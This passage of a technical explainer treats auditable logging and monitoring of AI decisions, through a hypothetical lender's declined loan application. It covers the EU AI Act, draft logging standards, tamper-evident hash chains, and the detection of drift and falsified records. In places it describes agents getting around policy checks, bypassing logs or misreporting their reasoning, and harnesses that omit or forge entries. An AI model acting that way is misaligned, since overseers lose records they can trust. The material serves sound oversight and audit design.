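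There could still be some records that neither company has to keep. The lender only has to keep logs under its control, which excludes those on the supplier's servers. Article 19 does not require the supplier to keep them either, because it applies to providers of high-risk systems and the supplier offers only a general model. If the lender wants the supplier's record of which model answered application 4417, it should require that record in the contract.

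### Whether the Act requires every prompt and output

The Act does not require a company to log every prompt and output. Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer to monitor how the system operates

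The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. Article 12 sets minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can for example compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. As the European Commission's *Article 12* page shows, those logs must include:

- the start and end of each use, with dates and times
- the reference database that the system searched
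- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The Act forbids deployers from acting on such an identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The fourth field records who those people were.

Even this list does not cover every input. If a camera scans 5,000 faces and the system matches three, the minimum record contains input data for those three. It would be odd for the Act to require a loan system to log every input and output but require less of a system that identifies people in a crowd.

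However, a lender would struggle to justify a log that contained only error messages and left out the loan system's recommendations. The risks that Article 12 refers to include risks to fundamental rights, and discrimination would show up in the recommendations. A deployer also can't monitor a loan system without knowing what it recommended. The case for storing the full text of every prompt is weaker. The lender could perhaps satisfy Article 12 by logging the application's main figures, the recommendation, the configuration and any errors, but it would then have no copy of the retired policy passage that led to the electrician's application being declined.

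A company that logs more than the law requires may also have to keep the extra logs. Articles 19 and 26 refer to the logs that a system generates automatically, and do not distinguish between entries the law requires and entries the company chose to add. Read literally, they would require a lender that automatically logs full prompts to keep those for six months too, unless data protection law provides otherwise.

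### Explaining an individual decision

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of a decision's main elements and the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a stand-alone high-risk system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

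A proper answer to the electrician would state that a model recommended the decline, that an underwriter confirmed it after seeing a five-word summary, and that the length of the trading history was decisive. The lender would need its record of the review to describe the underwriter's part. It would also need the retrieved passages to discover that the model's reason was wrong, and without them it would repeat that reason to the electrician.

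The three purposes in Article 12 do not include explaining individual decisions. A lender that designed its log only for those purposes could therefore comply with Article 12 and still be unable to give a useful answer under Article 86.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right before December 2027. The July amendment postponed the chapter's sections on classifying high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so its date did not change, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them were postponed.

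### Two draft standards for AI logs

Since the Act leaves companies to work out which events are relevant, standards bodies are preparing more detailed instructions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), is a draft of prEN 18229-1, which builds on the international text. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

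The international draft groups the triggers for a log entry into three categories:

| Trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, users' requests and their outcomes |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, model drift |
| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits |

According to VDE, a German technical association, the draft's clause on what to log covers error codes and messages, their severity and impact, and the state of the system at the time. It also covers how the system handled the error, including retries, fallbacks, user notices and escalation to a person. The clause also includes timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

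Most of this information would not help with application 4417, because nothing crashed, the application was ordinary, and nobody attacked the system. The request and its outcome would each trigger a log entry, but there would be few error details to record. A check for unwanted bias could have triggered another entry if the lender had set it to compare self-employed applicants with everyone else. The lender would still have to log the retrieved text and the version of the search index to find the retired passage.

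The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers often can't know what is important to log until the system is running, and that this can change as users' needs and operating conditions change. The European draft includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. The electrician's complaint could prompt the lender to make such a reassessment and start recording document versions.

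The European draft also requires that, if a harm is irreversible, logs be kept until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. Suppose people usually learn that a lender wrongly declined them only when they talk to a broker a year later. If the harm can no longer be undone by then, a lender following this rule could not delete its logs after six months.

The European draft sets a more modest aim for traceability. The logs must allow an authority or provider to reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Both checks concern the system as a whole, so the log for the Tuesday when the search retrieved the old rule might pass without showing why the electrician was declined. The lender was running its usual model that day, and using it to advise on loans.

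Neither standard was final in June 2026. Smith reported that month that the international text had reached the final-draft stage and the European one had gone out for comments. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, refers to a 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 24970 but still lists the European version as a final draft. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 and the European version of the international standard two weeks later. If it keeps to these dates, providers of stand-alone systems will have about six months to adapt before their duties begin. A company that designs its logs now can use the drafts as a checklist, but the drafts may still change, and following them does not yet give the company the legal presumption.

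### American guidance and state rules

In the United States, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokerage firms, gives more specific advice. Its 2026 oversight report lists practices such as storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version a firm used and when, and having people check outputs for errors and bias. A firm that followed this advice would have much of what an investigator needs, though the list does not specifically mention retrieved passages.

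The report is guidance and creates no new rules, so a broker does not break a rule merely by failing to log prompts. Existing rules on supervision and records still apply when a firm uses AI. For example, a broker that sends a customer an email written by a model must keep that email like any other business correspondence.

Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months. The rule covers both inputs and outputs, such as a job applicant's answers and the resulting score. It defines what employers must keep by the data about each person rather than by a list of events. If the lender used the same model to rank candidates for underwriting jobs, California would require it to keep those records for four years, but this rule would not cover its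 loan applications.

If a job applicant in California complains after three years, the data should therefore still exist. Whether it is enough to settle the complaint depends on what the employer recorded, and the same is true of the lender's logs.

### Five conditions for settling whether someone kept a rule

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict about an AI agent. They divide the verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part needs its own condition:

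| Condition | The auditor's question | What application 4417 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The recommendation, review and letter, each with its details |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any retries, failed checks or earlier answers |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Every field on which the rule depends |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the mailing system back to the person or component that caused the decline |
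| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes, ideally with digital signatures |

A log can meet some of the conditions and fail others. To illustrate lifecycle coverage, Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the email, and the agent changes the text, gets a person's approval and sends it. If the log contains only the query and the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent's first email passed the check or the agent found a way around it.

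In the lender's case, the model might first have recommended approval in a format the software could not read, then recommended a decline when the software repeated the call. A log of only the second call would not show that the model had given two different answers to the same application.

Responsibility can also be hard to trace. If one agent passes a task to another, which then calls an outside service, the log may show only the agent that made the call. Nian and colleagues want the chain of responsibility to run back to whoever started the task. An auditor could follow that chain for the electrician's letter from the mailing system to the underwriter's confirmation. But the engineer who rebuilt the search index did not start this task or pass it on, so the auditor would also need the configuration records.

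Nian and colleagues checked 11 earlier works against these five conditions and concluded that none met them all. They credited the audit trails of Ojewale and colleagues with strong protection against tampering. However, those trails follow a model from training to deployment and do not record an agent's retries, approvals or tool calls.

### How one missing field can leave a rule undecidable

An auditor who checks a log against a rule can reach one of three results: the organisation complied, it violated the rule, or the rule is undecidable because the log does not contain enough information. Nian and colleagues state that a rule is undecidable from the log if some field it requires is missing from the records of every step that could help to decide it.

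Suppose the lender has a rule that an underwriter must review every decline of a loan of $15,000 or more before the letter goes out. At $20,000, application 4417 falls under the rule. An auditor needs five fields:

| Required field | Step that could supply it | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Model call | Decline |
| Amount | Application | $20,000 |
| Whether a person made the choice | Review | Missing |
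| Time of the choice | Review | 09:20:11 |
| Time of the letter | Mailing system | 15:30 |

The review entry reads "Confirmed, 09:20:11". Normally an underwriter confirms a recommendation by clicking a button. But suppose an engineer once added a setting that confirms recommendations automatically when the queue gets long, and the software writes the same entry either way. With 38 other applications waiting, either underwriter 12 or the setting could have confirmed the decline. The lender followed its rule only if underwriter 12 clicked the button, and no analysis of the log could show the auditor whether that happened.

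Logging more events of the same kind would not help. The lender records 60,000 spans a day, or almost 22 million a year. If none of them shows whether a person or a setting made the choice, the auditor still can't tell after a year of logs. The same information is missing for every large decline the lender has logged, because all the entries have the same format.

The usual measures of a log's quality could still look good. Nian and colleagues measure coverage as the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all, and fidelity as the average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. Suppose the relevant actions are the search, the model call, the review and the letter. All four appear, so coverage is 100%. Three are complete and the review has three of its four fields, so fidelity is

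(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4 = 94%.

The rule on large declines remains undecidable, because the missing quarter of one entry contains the field that matters.

Nian and colleagues therefore also count the share of rules that an auditor can decide. If the lender has 20 such rules and three of them depend on whether a person made the choice, the share is 17 out of 20, or 85%. This figure is more useful to the lender than the other two because it leads directly to the three rules and the field they all need. The lender could calculate it before any dispute by writing down its rules, listing the fields each one needs and looking for those fields in a few real traces.

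Complying with the AI Act would not necessarily reveal the gap. The Act's explicit requirement to log who verified a result applies only to remote biometric identification. A lender could reasonably argue that its log served the three purposes in Article 12 and still be unable to prove that an underwriter had looked at even one of the large loan applications it declined.

### When a missing field does not matter

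Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition is not deep. It follows almost immediately from their definition, under which a rule is decidable only if the log contains every required field. That definition is stricter than it needs to be. If the log omitted the amount for application 4417 but showed that a person had reviewed the decline before the letter went out, the lender would have followed its rule whatever the amount was. If the letter had gone out at 09:15, before anyone or anything had confirmed the decline, the lender would have broken the rule no matter who confirmed it at 09:20.

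A missing field matters when its possible values would lead to different verdicts. The lender can test this by filling in each possible value and checking whether the verdict changes. It does for the automatic setting, so the auditor can't decide.

A log with a field for the reviewer may still not show who reviewed an application. The field may be empty for application 4417, or it may contain "system" for both people and automatic settings. The lender has to check the values as well as the column headings.

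"Undecidable" means that the auditor can't tell from the log alone whether the confirmation came from a person. The auditor could still ask underwriter 12, check login records, or find out whether the automatic setting was on that morning. If the configuration records show that it was off, the confirmation must have come from a person. But these sources may disappear or become less reliable with time. The underwriter reviews many applications a day and is unlikely to remember one from four months ago.

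Sometimes an auditor can recover missing information from the output itself. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The method also requires adding the signal when the agent writes the text. It would not help with the electrician's letter, because the wording is the same whether a person or a setting confirmed the decline.

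### Checking the rule when the decision is made

The lender could avoid much of this difficulty by checking the rule just before sending the letter, when all the facts are available. The software would look for a person's confirmation and store the result with the fields it used and the version of the rule. Nian and colleagues cite a similar tool for agents, Aegis, which intercepts each tool call, compares it with the rules in force, and saves the call, the time and the decision. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a language model usually takes seconds.

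A missing review entry could mean that the review was skipped or that logging failed. Nian and colleagues suggest recording when each phase starts and ends, but treat the problem as unsolved. The European draft standard's definition of an event is useful here because it includes an expected change that does not occur. As soon as the model recommends a large decline, the lender's software could log that a review is due. If the letter goes out with that entry still open, the software could record the missing review as an event. The auditor would then have positive evidence of a violation instead of a gap to interpret.

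These suggestions are better supported by argument than by experience. Nian and colleagues tested their methods with their own tools and have not yet fully audited a deployed system. They also don't say how much coverage or fidelity is enough, which probably depends on the organisation's rules and the potential harm.

The framework covers only rules that software can check from recorded fields, such as "a person must confirm every large decline." It does not cover a rule like "the person must consider the application properly." If the review entry had named underwriter 12, the log would have shown that the lender followed its rule on application 4417, even though the decline was wrong.

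## Proving that a log is complete and unaltered

An entry that names underwriter 12 as the reviewer is good evidence only if nobody could have edited it. Suppose the lender has added the missing field, and the entry for application 4417 reads "Confirmed by automatic setting". After the complaint, an employee who wants to hide the breach changes it to "Confirmed by underwriter 12". An auditor needs a way to detect that change, and also needs to know whether the log ever contained every event, which is a problem with different remedies.

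### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues, whose five conditions for an audit include the integrity of the evidence, grade it on four levels:

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Editable table | None | Anyone with write access can change an entry without leaving a trace |
| Append-only storage | The storage system refuses edits and deletions | An administrator may be able to lift the restriction |
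| Hash chain | A changed entry no longer fits the entries after it | Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute the hashes |
| Digital signatures | Outsiders can check the entries without relying on the original system | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false version |

A digital signature is a code that software computes from a text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If the lender signs each log entry, an intruder who gets into its database but not its key store can't forge an entry, although the lender still can.

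Most agents still have the lowest level of log protection. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), they typically keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

### How a hash chain reveals an edit

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the previous one. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes a chain for decisions on whether agents may act, which follows the formula

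hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, ‖ joins two texts end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. SHA-256 is a common hash function that turns a text of any length into 32 bytes. The software writes each entry in a standard format before hashing it, because the same fields in a different order would produce a different hash.

The lender's chain for application 4417 could contain these three entries, with invented hashes:

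| Entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decline recommended, 09:14:11 | a41c… | a41c… |
| 2. Confirmed by automatic setting, 09:20:11 (edited to "by underwriter 12") | 7be0… | d95f… |
| 3. Letter posted, 15:30 | 03d8… | c612… |

The auditor recomputes the hashes from the top. The first matches, but the second comes out as d95f… instead of 7be0…, which reveals the edit. If the employee had also replaced the second stored hash with d95f…, the mismatch would move to the third entry, because the software computed the third hash, 03d8…, from 7be0…. To hide the edit, the employee would have to replace every hash from the second entry to the end of the log.

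### Proving that one record belongs to a log of a million

A hash chain is inefficient for checking a single record. To verify an early entry in a million-entry log against the final hash, an auditor needs every later entry and has to recompute almost the whole chain.

A Merkle tree shortens this. Suppose a log has four records, A to D. The software hashes each record, then hashes A's and B's hashes together and C's and D's hashes together. It hashes these two results together to get the root. To prove that C is in the log, the lender supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and checks that the outcome equals the root.

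Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so proving that one record belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't need to see any other applicant's record.

### Why somebody else has to keep the root

An operator who controls the whole log can rebuild it. The lender produces 60,000 spans a day, so after four months about 7 million entries follow the one the employee changed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a measured time of about 48 microseconds per event for a chained log on an ordinary computer. At that speed, the employee could recompute the chain in about six minutes, and it would then pass every internal check.

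The rebuilt chain ends in a different hash, so an auditor can detect the change by comparing that hash with an earlier copy, if someone outside the lender kept one. The outsider should also keep the number of entries. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that cutting the newest entries off a valid chain leaves a shorter chain that is also valid.

*CATP* (2026), which evaluates an audit tool for agents, tested this on a log of 600 entries. An outside auditor had kept the roots from entries 200 and 400. The log passed the tool's own check both when cut to 550 entries and when cut to 350. The auditor could detect only the cut to 350, because the remaining entries could not reproduce the root from entry 400. Similarly, if the lender sent its root to an outside witness every midnight, an employee could still rewrite the current day's entries without detection, but not last week's.

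A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different readers, which is called a split-view attack. Each version would pass its own checks. According to *Fortress* (2026), the usual defences are to publish roots on a bulletin board that everyone can read or to have observers compare the roots they receive. Another defence, described in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), is to accept a root only if independent witnesses have also signed it.

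The best-known public system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *VCT* (2026) describes how the system combines Merkle trees with signed roots and consistency proofs. The consistency proofs show that a later version of the log still contains the earlier one unchanged. However, a formal analysis in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) found that if a log's operator is dishonest, readers cannot count on the published log to contain every certificate that browsers have accepted.

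### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these methods in a prototype. It records each of an agent's actions with the related policy checks, approvals and effects, and links the entries in a chain. It builds a Merkle tree for every batch of 100 events, links the tree's root to the previous one, and publishes the linked root on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The chain contains only fixed-size records with hashes of the contents. The prototype stores the contents separately, which makes personal data easier to delete.

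They tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions and measured how often each layer revealed it:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

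The chain missed only changes to the last entry, because there was no later entry to check it against. The Merkle tree caught those changes because it had already recorded the entry's hash when the batch closed. There were no false alarms. The test tried each kind of tampering at only ten positions, so it mainly confirms that the layers work as designed. Until a batch closes, no published root protects its entries.

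The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the software had to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction. Publishing the roots would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on Ethereum, or about $1.40 a day for the lender. Publishing them on Ethereum itself would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events.

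The lender probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend using one for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral witness. If the lender and its auditor can agree on a witness in advance, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

### Events that never reached the log

All these checks apply only to entries that exist. If the lender's software never records the review of application 4417, the chain links the recommendation directly to the letter and is still valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not guarantee completeness.

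*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that stronger hashing cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose an agent's log lists two emails, both approved by a person. The agent may have sent only those two, or also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log, its signatures and any roots that witnesses hold are identical in both cases, so no check of them can tell the cases apart. One unapproved email can disprove the claim that a person approves every email, but proving the claim requires an independent record of all emails the agent sent.

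Entries can also disappear by accident. Shaw repeatedly crashed a database that confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. In five runs, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still passed its checks. The remedy is to save the record before releasing the decision. Shaw tested a system that does this, using 70 runs and 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and a full disk. Across 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision that clients received.

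The safer order limits speed. On the laptop used for the tests, one customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with 99% of them arriving within half a second. The lender receives 10,000 applications a day, or about one every nine seconds. The log can also contain decisions that had no effect. In Shaw's tests, it recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An entry that permits a letter therefore doesn't prove that the lender sent it.

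Sequence numbers can reveal a missing entry if the software assigns them before the entry can be lost. If the database numbers entries as it saves them, an entry lost before then leaves no gap. The lender should instead use the numbers that its intake system assigns to applications on arrival. If the log then jumps from 4416 to 4418, application 4417 is missing. Losing the day's last entries leaves no gap either, so the auditor also needs the intake system's total for the day.

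Start and end markers help show whether the log of steps within an application is complete. A review with a start marker but no end marker either stopped halfway or lost part of its record. If the logging software was switched off, both markers will be missing. Shaw describes a related gap marker for systems that let an action go ahead when the decision service is down. Before the action runs, the client saves a note to its own disk that the action has no recorded decision, so that an auditor can find the gap later.

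The code around the model (the harness) should write all these entries. Shah and Kathrotia recommend this because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, and they want the harness to write to a store that the agent cannot modify. An agent could still act through a channel that the harness does not log.

### Comparing the log with a second record

A harness can also leave things out of a log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and asks for a single one, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the saved logs revealed it. The researchers also made another harness omit or invent a message in each of 28 runs, and the harness's own hash chain still passed every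 check. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

The proposed remedy is a second log that the harness cannot alter. A separate program records all traffic between the harness and the model, along with every process started and every file changed. Software then compares the two logs. The harness omitted any message that appears only in the second log, and invented or changed any message that appears only in its own. Using rules fixed before the test, this comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations, and the check for invented or changed messages raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In another set of runs, a language model that read only the harness's logs detected 49% of the alterations.

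The comparison can fail if false information reaches both logs. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues had the harness change any failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The traffic records then agreed with the false log. In all 11 runs where a test had failed, the record of processes still showed the failure. Likewise, if a bug changed the electrician's 14 months of trading to 4 before the model call, the lender's log and the provider's record would both show 4, and only the application form would reveal the error.

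A lender without a second log can start by comparing its log with the provider's bill. Suppose the lender logged 10,000 model calls on Tuesday and the provider charged for 10,037. The other 37 may be retries that the software did not log, or calls by another program on the same account. A bill that gives only totals can't show which calls are missing, and an omitted call and an invented one would cancel out. The bill covers only model calls, so the lender has to compare the letters in its log with the mailing company's count and the payments with the bank statement.

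Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a second source of records for every kind of consequential action and routinely comparing it with the agent's log. In one of their examples, a signed agent log contains three emails and passes its checks, but the company's mail server shows four. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The comparison reveals the extra email, but the company needs another record to find out who sent it.

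Protected hardware can supply some independent evidence when no second party is available. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. It proposes adding a chip-issued certificate that shows which software wrote the log, much as an aircraft also carries a recorder sealed by its manufacturer. The certificate does not prove that every action passed through that software.

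### Joining the provider's records to the lender's

The provider can supply stronger evidence than a bill if it keeps a copy of each call. Dai and colleagues used model response identifiers to retrieve the provider's copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched their second log exactly. This check also protects against an operator who rewrites both of its own logs, because the operator can't change the provider's copies.

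For application 4417, the two companies could join their records on the response identifier:

| Field | Lender's record | Provider's record |
|---|---|---|
| Response identifier | r-83af | r-83af |
| Own reference | Application 4417 | Customer account 206 |
| Hash of the request | c07e… | c07e… |
| Hash of the answer | 5b19… | 5b19… |
| Model | advisor-2 requested | advisor-2-2026-08-14 served |
| Information the other lacks | Underwriter's decision, letter | Server and its software version |

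A timestamp alone would not reliably link the two companies' records, because their clocks may differ and the lender may send several requests in the same second. The companies also have to agree on a standard format, or the same contents will produce different hashes. If the response identifiers match but the answer hashes do not, one company's copy has changed. The comparison works without the provider learning what happened to the electrician.

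Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers and event formats so that model providers, companies that fine-tune models and deployers can link their audit trails. The Agent Flight Recorder extends the idea to agents that pass tasks between organisations. If the lender's agent asked a credit bureau's agent for a report, the bureau's entry would contain the hash of the lender's request and the limits of what the lender had authorised. If the lender later substituted a different request, its hash would not match the one in the bureau's entry. This works only if both companies still have their records when a dispute arises, so the lender should agree a retention period with its provider in advance.

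### Recovering who wrote what when the logs are gone

Sometimes an auditor has only the final text, for example after someone has copied an agent's report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes implicit execution tracing, a method for such cases that hides a signal in the text that can show which agent wrote which part. Each agent has a secret key, which slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others as the agent writes. An auditor with a register of the keys compares overlapping stretches of 64 tokens with every key. A change in the best-matching key suggests that another agent took over.

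Its accuracy per token was 82% to 87%, compared with less than 33% for two language models that worked from the text alone and 74% to 84% for two existing watermarking methods, which hide similar signals in text.

The recovered labels are less useful for finding out which agent caused a failure. After the researchers removed the agents' names from logs of failed runs, a language model identified the responsible agent in less than a quarter of cases, even with the recovered labels. With the original names, it did so in 33% to 54% of cases.

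The signal also weakens when somebody rewrites the text. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered the share of correctly assigned tokens by about five percentage points. The method assumes that every agent cooperates, and the researchers did not test it against anyone trying to remove or forge the signal. The lender could not add the signal itself, because the provider controls how the model picks its tokens. The model's answer on application 4417 is also far shorter than 64 tokens. Even for a long report, the method would recover only who wrote each part, not the tool calls or approvals.

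## Monitoring many decisions for problems

Nobody at the lender reads 10,000 records a day, so even a complete and unaltered log would not have drawn attention to application 4417. Monitoring condenses these records into a few numbers for an analyst to watch and a short list of cases for a reviewer to open.

### Turning records into signals

The simplest signal is a rate, such as the share of applications that the model recommends declining. A distribution, such as how the model's stated reasons divide among ten categories, gives more detail. The lender can calculate either from the applications, the retrieved passages or the recommendations, and its choice determines which faults it can detect. On the Tuesday after the index rebuild, the applications were no different from Monday's, so checking them would have found nothing. The first sign was in the retrieved passages, because the hash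 71ad… appeared in hundreds of Tuesday's prompts and none of Monday's. The decline rate for self-employed applicants then rose from 30% to 45%.

If the lender uses an agent, it can also count the spans in each run. Wang and colleagues describe agents that delegate a task repeatedly until they reach a limit, and others that stop before the work is done. The first fault produces unusually long traces and the second unusually short ones, so the count can reveal them even if neither causes an early error message.

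### Testing for drift

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of a system's inputs or outputs. Lenders often measure it with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of each category in two periods:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ),

where pⱼ is the share of category j in a reference period and qⱼ is its share now. For the self-employed applicants, declines went from 30% to 45% and approvals from 70% to 55%, so

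PSI = (0.30 − 0.45) ln(0.30 / 0.45) + (0.70 − 0.55) ln(0.70 / 0.55) = 0.061 + 0.036 = 0.097.

Under the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, and 0.25 or more means action is needed. The lender would therefore have dismissed a fault that increased declined applications by half.

Ba (2026) explains in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these cutoffs have no statistical basis, because the size of chance variations depends on the number of categories and records. Following earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, Ba instead multiplies the PSI by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of records in the two periods. Without drift, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of categories, so with two categories it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. If the reference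 period contains 12,000 self-employed applicants and Tuesday has 400, the result is 387 × 0.097 = 37.5, almost ten times the 3.84 cutoff. The same calculation for all applicants gives about 1.65, which would not raise an alarm.

When the reference period is much longer than the current one, analysts can multiply the PSI by m. This shortcut fails if the two periods are equally long. With five categories, it then raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 31%, according to Ba.

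With few records, the rule of thumb has the opposite problem and produces false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without any drift, using a PSI cutoff of 0.2 and ten categories for each feature. With 50 records a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. The average fell to 12 days with 150 records and to fewer than two with 200. Ba's formula explains this, because with ten categories and a large reference period, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9/m for m records, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.018 for 500. A lender that split its self-employed applicants into small regional groups could get an alarm every day even without drift.

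*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that rare categories can also cause false alarms. If a region's share of applications falls from 2% to 0.1%, that change alone adds 0.057 to the PSI. If its share falls to zero, the PSI is undefined. The paper recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence for such data because it is still defined when a category is empty.

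Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If the lender runs 14 independent tests a day, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Singh reports that the correction reduces false alarms but misses more real drift, although the paper's detailed counts of false alarms are the same with and without it. Ba instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms.

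A drift alarm shows only that something has changed. An advertising campaign for van loans could set one off by bringing in more self-employed applicants, even if the system had no fault. And if the model wrongly declined 50 people and wrongly approved 50 others, the decline rate would stay the same, so an alarm on that rate would not go off.

### Waiting for outcomes and complaints

Repayment records are better evidence of whether an approval was right, but they arrive late. Suppose 1% of borrowers normally default within 90 days, and a new prompt template raises this to 1.5%. The lender approves about 7,000 applications a day, so one day's loans would lead to 105 early defaults instead of 70. That difference is more than four standard deviations, but the lender would see it only after 90 days, by which time it would have approved 630,000 more loans with the same template. The analyst also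 has to compare loans of the same age, because last week's borrowers have had little time to default and a simple default rate would make any new template look good.

Complaints can arrive sooner, but they are few. Suppose the lender normally gets 20 a day, and one in 20 wrongly declined applicants complains at once. The 60 extra declines a day would add three complaints, and the total would take about 20 days to reach three standard deviations above normal. If the software links each complaint to its trace, the analyst can separately count complaints from self-employed applicants, which would rise from fewer than one a day to almost four.

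Asking for feedback doesn't necessarily help. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues expected people to ignore automated surveys unless they were unhappy. Other people may not know they can report a problem, or may find reporting it too much trouble.

A user's reactions in a conversation can be evidence of a problem even if the user doesn't complain. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used models to search logged ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, and then to judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's rules for its models. In one, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro, ran it, and found that it had deleted whole rows of data. The fault only became clear from the user's annoyed reply. The electrician never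 talks to the lender's model, so the trace for application 4417 contains no such reply.

### Models that grade logged outputs

A model can also grade each logged recommendation against written criteria, such as whether the reason agrees with the lender's policy. This is often called "LLM-as-a-judge". If the grader were given only the stored prompt for application 4417, it would find the two-year rule there and mark the decline as consistent with policy. The lender's software has to give the grader the policy in force from a source other than the faulty search index.

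The lender then has to check the grader's judgments against those of underwriters. It can have underwriters label a set of past recommendations without seeing the grades, then calculate how often the grader passes correct recommendations and how often it catches wrong ones. The lender needs these two rates to correct the grader's overall score.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with a grader that passes 90% of right answers and, by mistake, 30% of wrong ones. If θ is the true share of right answers, the grader passes a share

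p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ), so θ = (p − 0.3) / 0.6.

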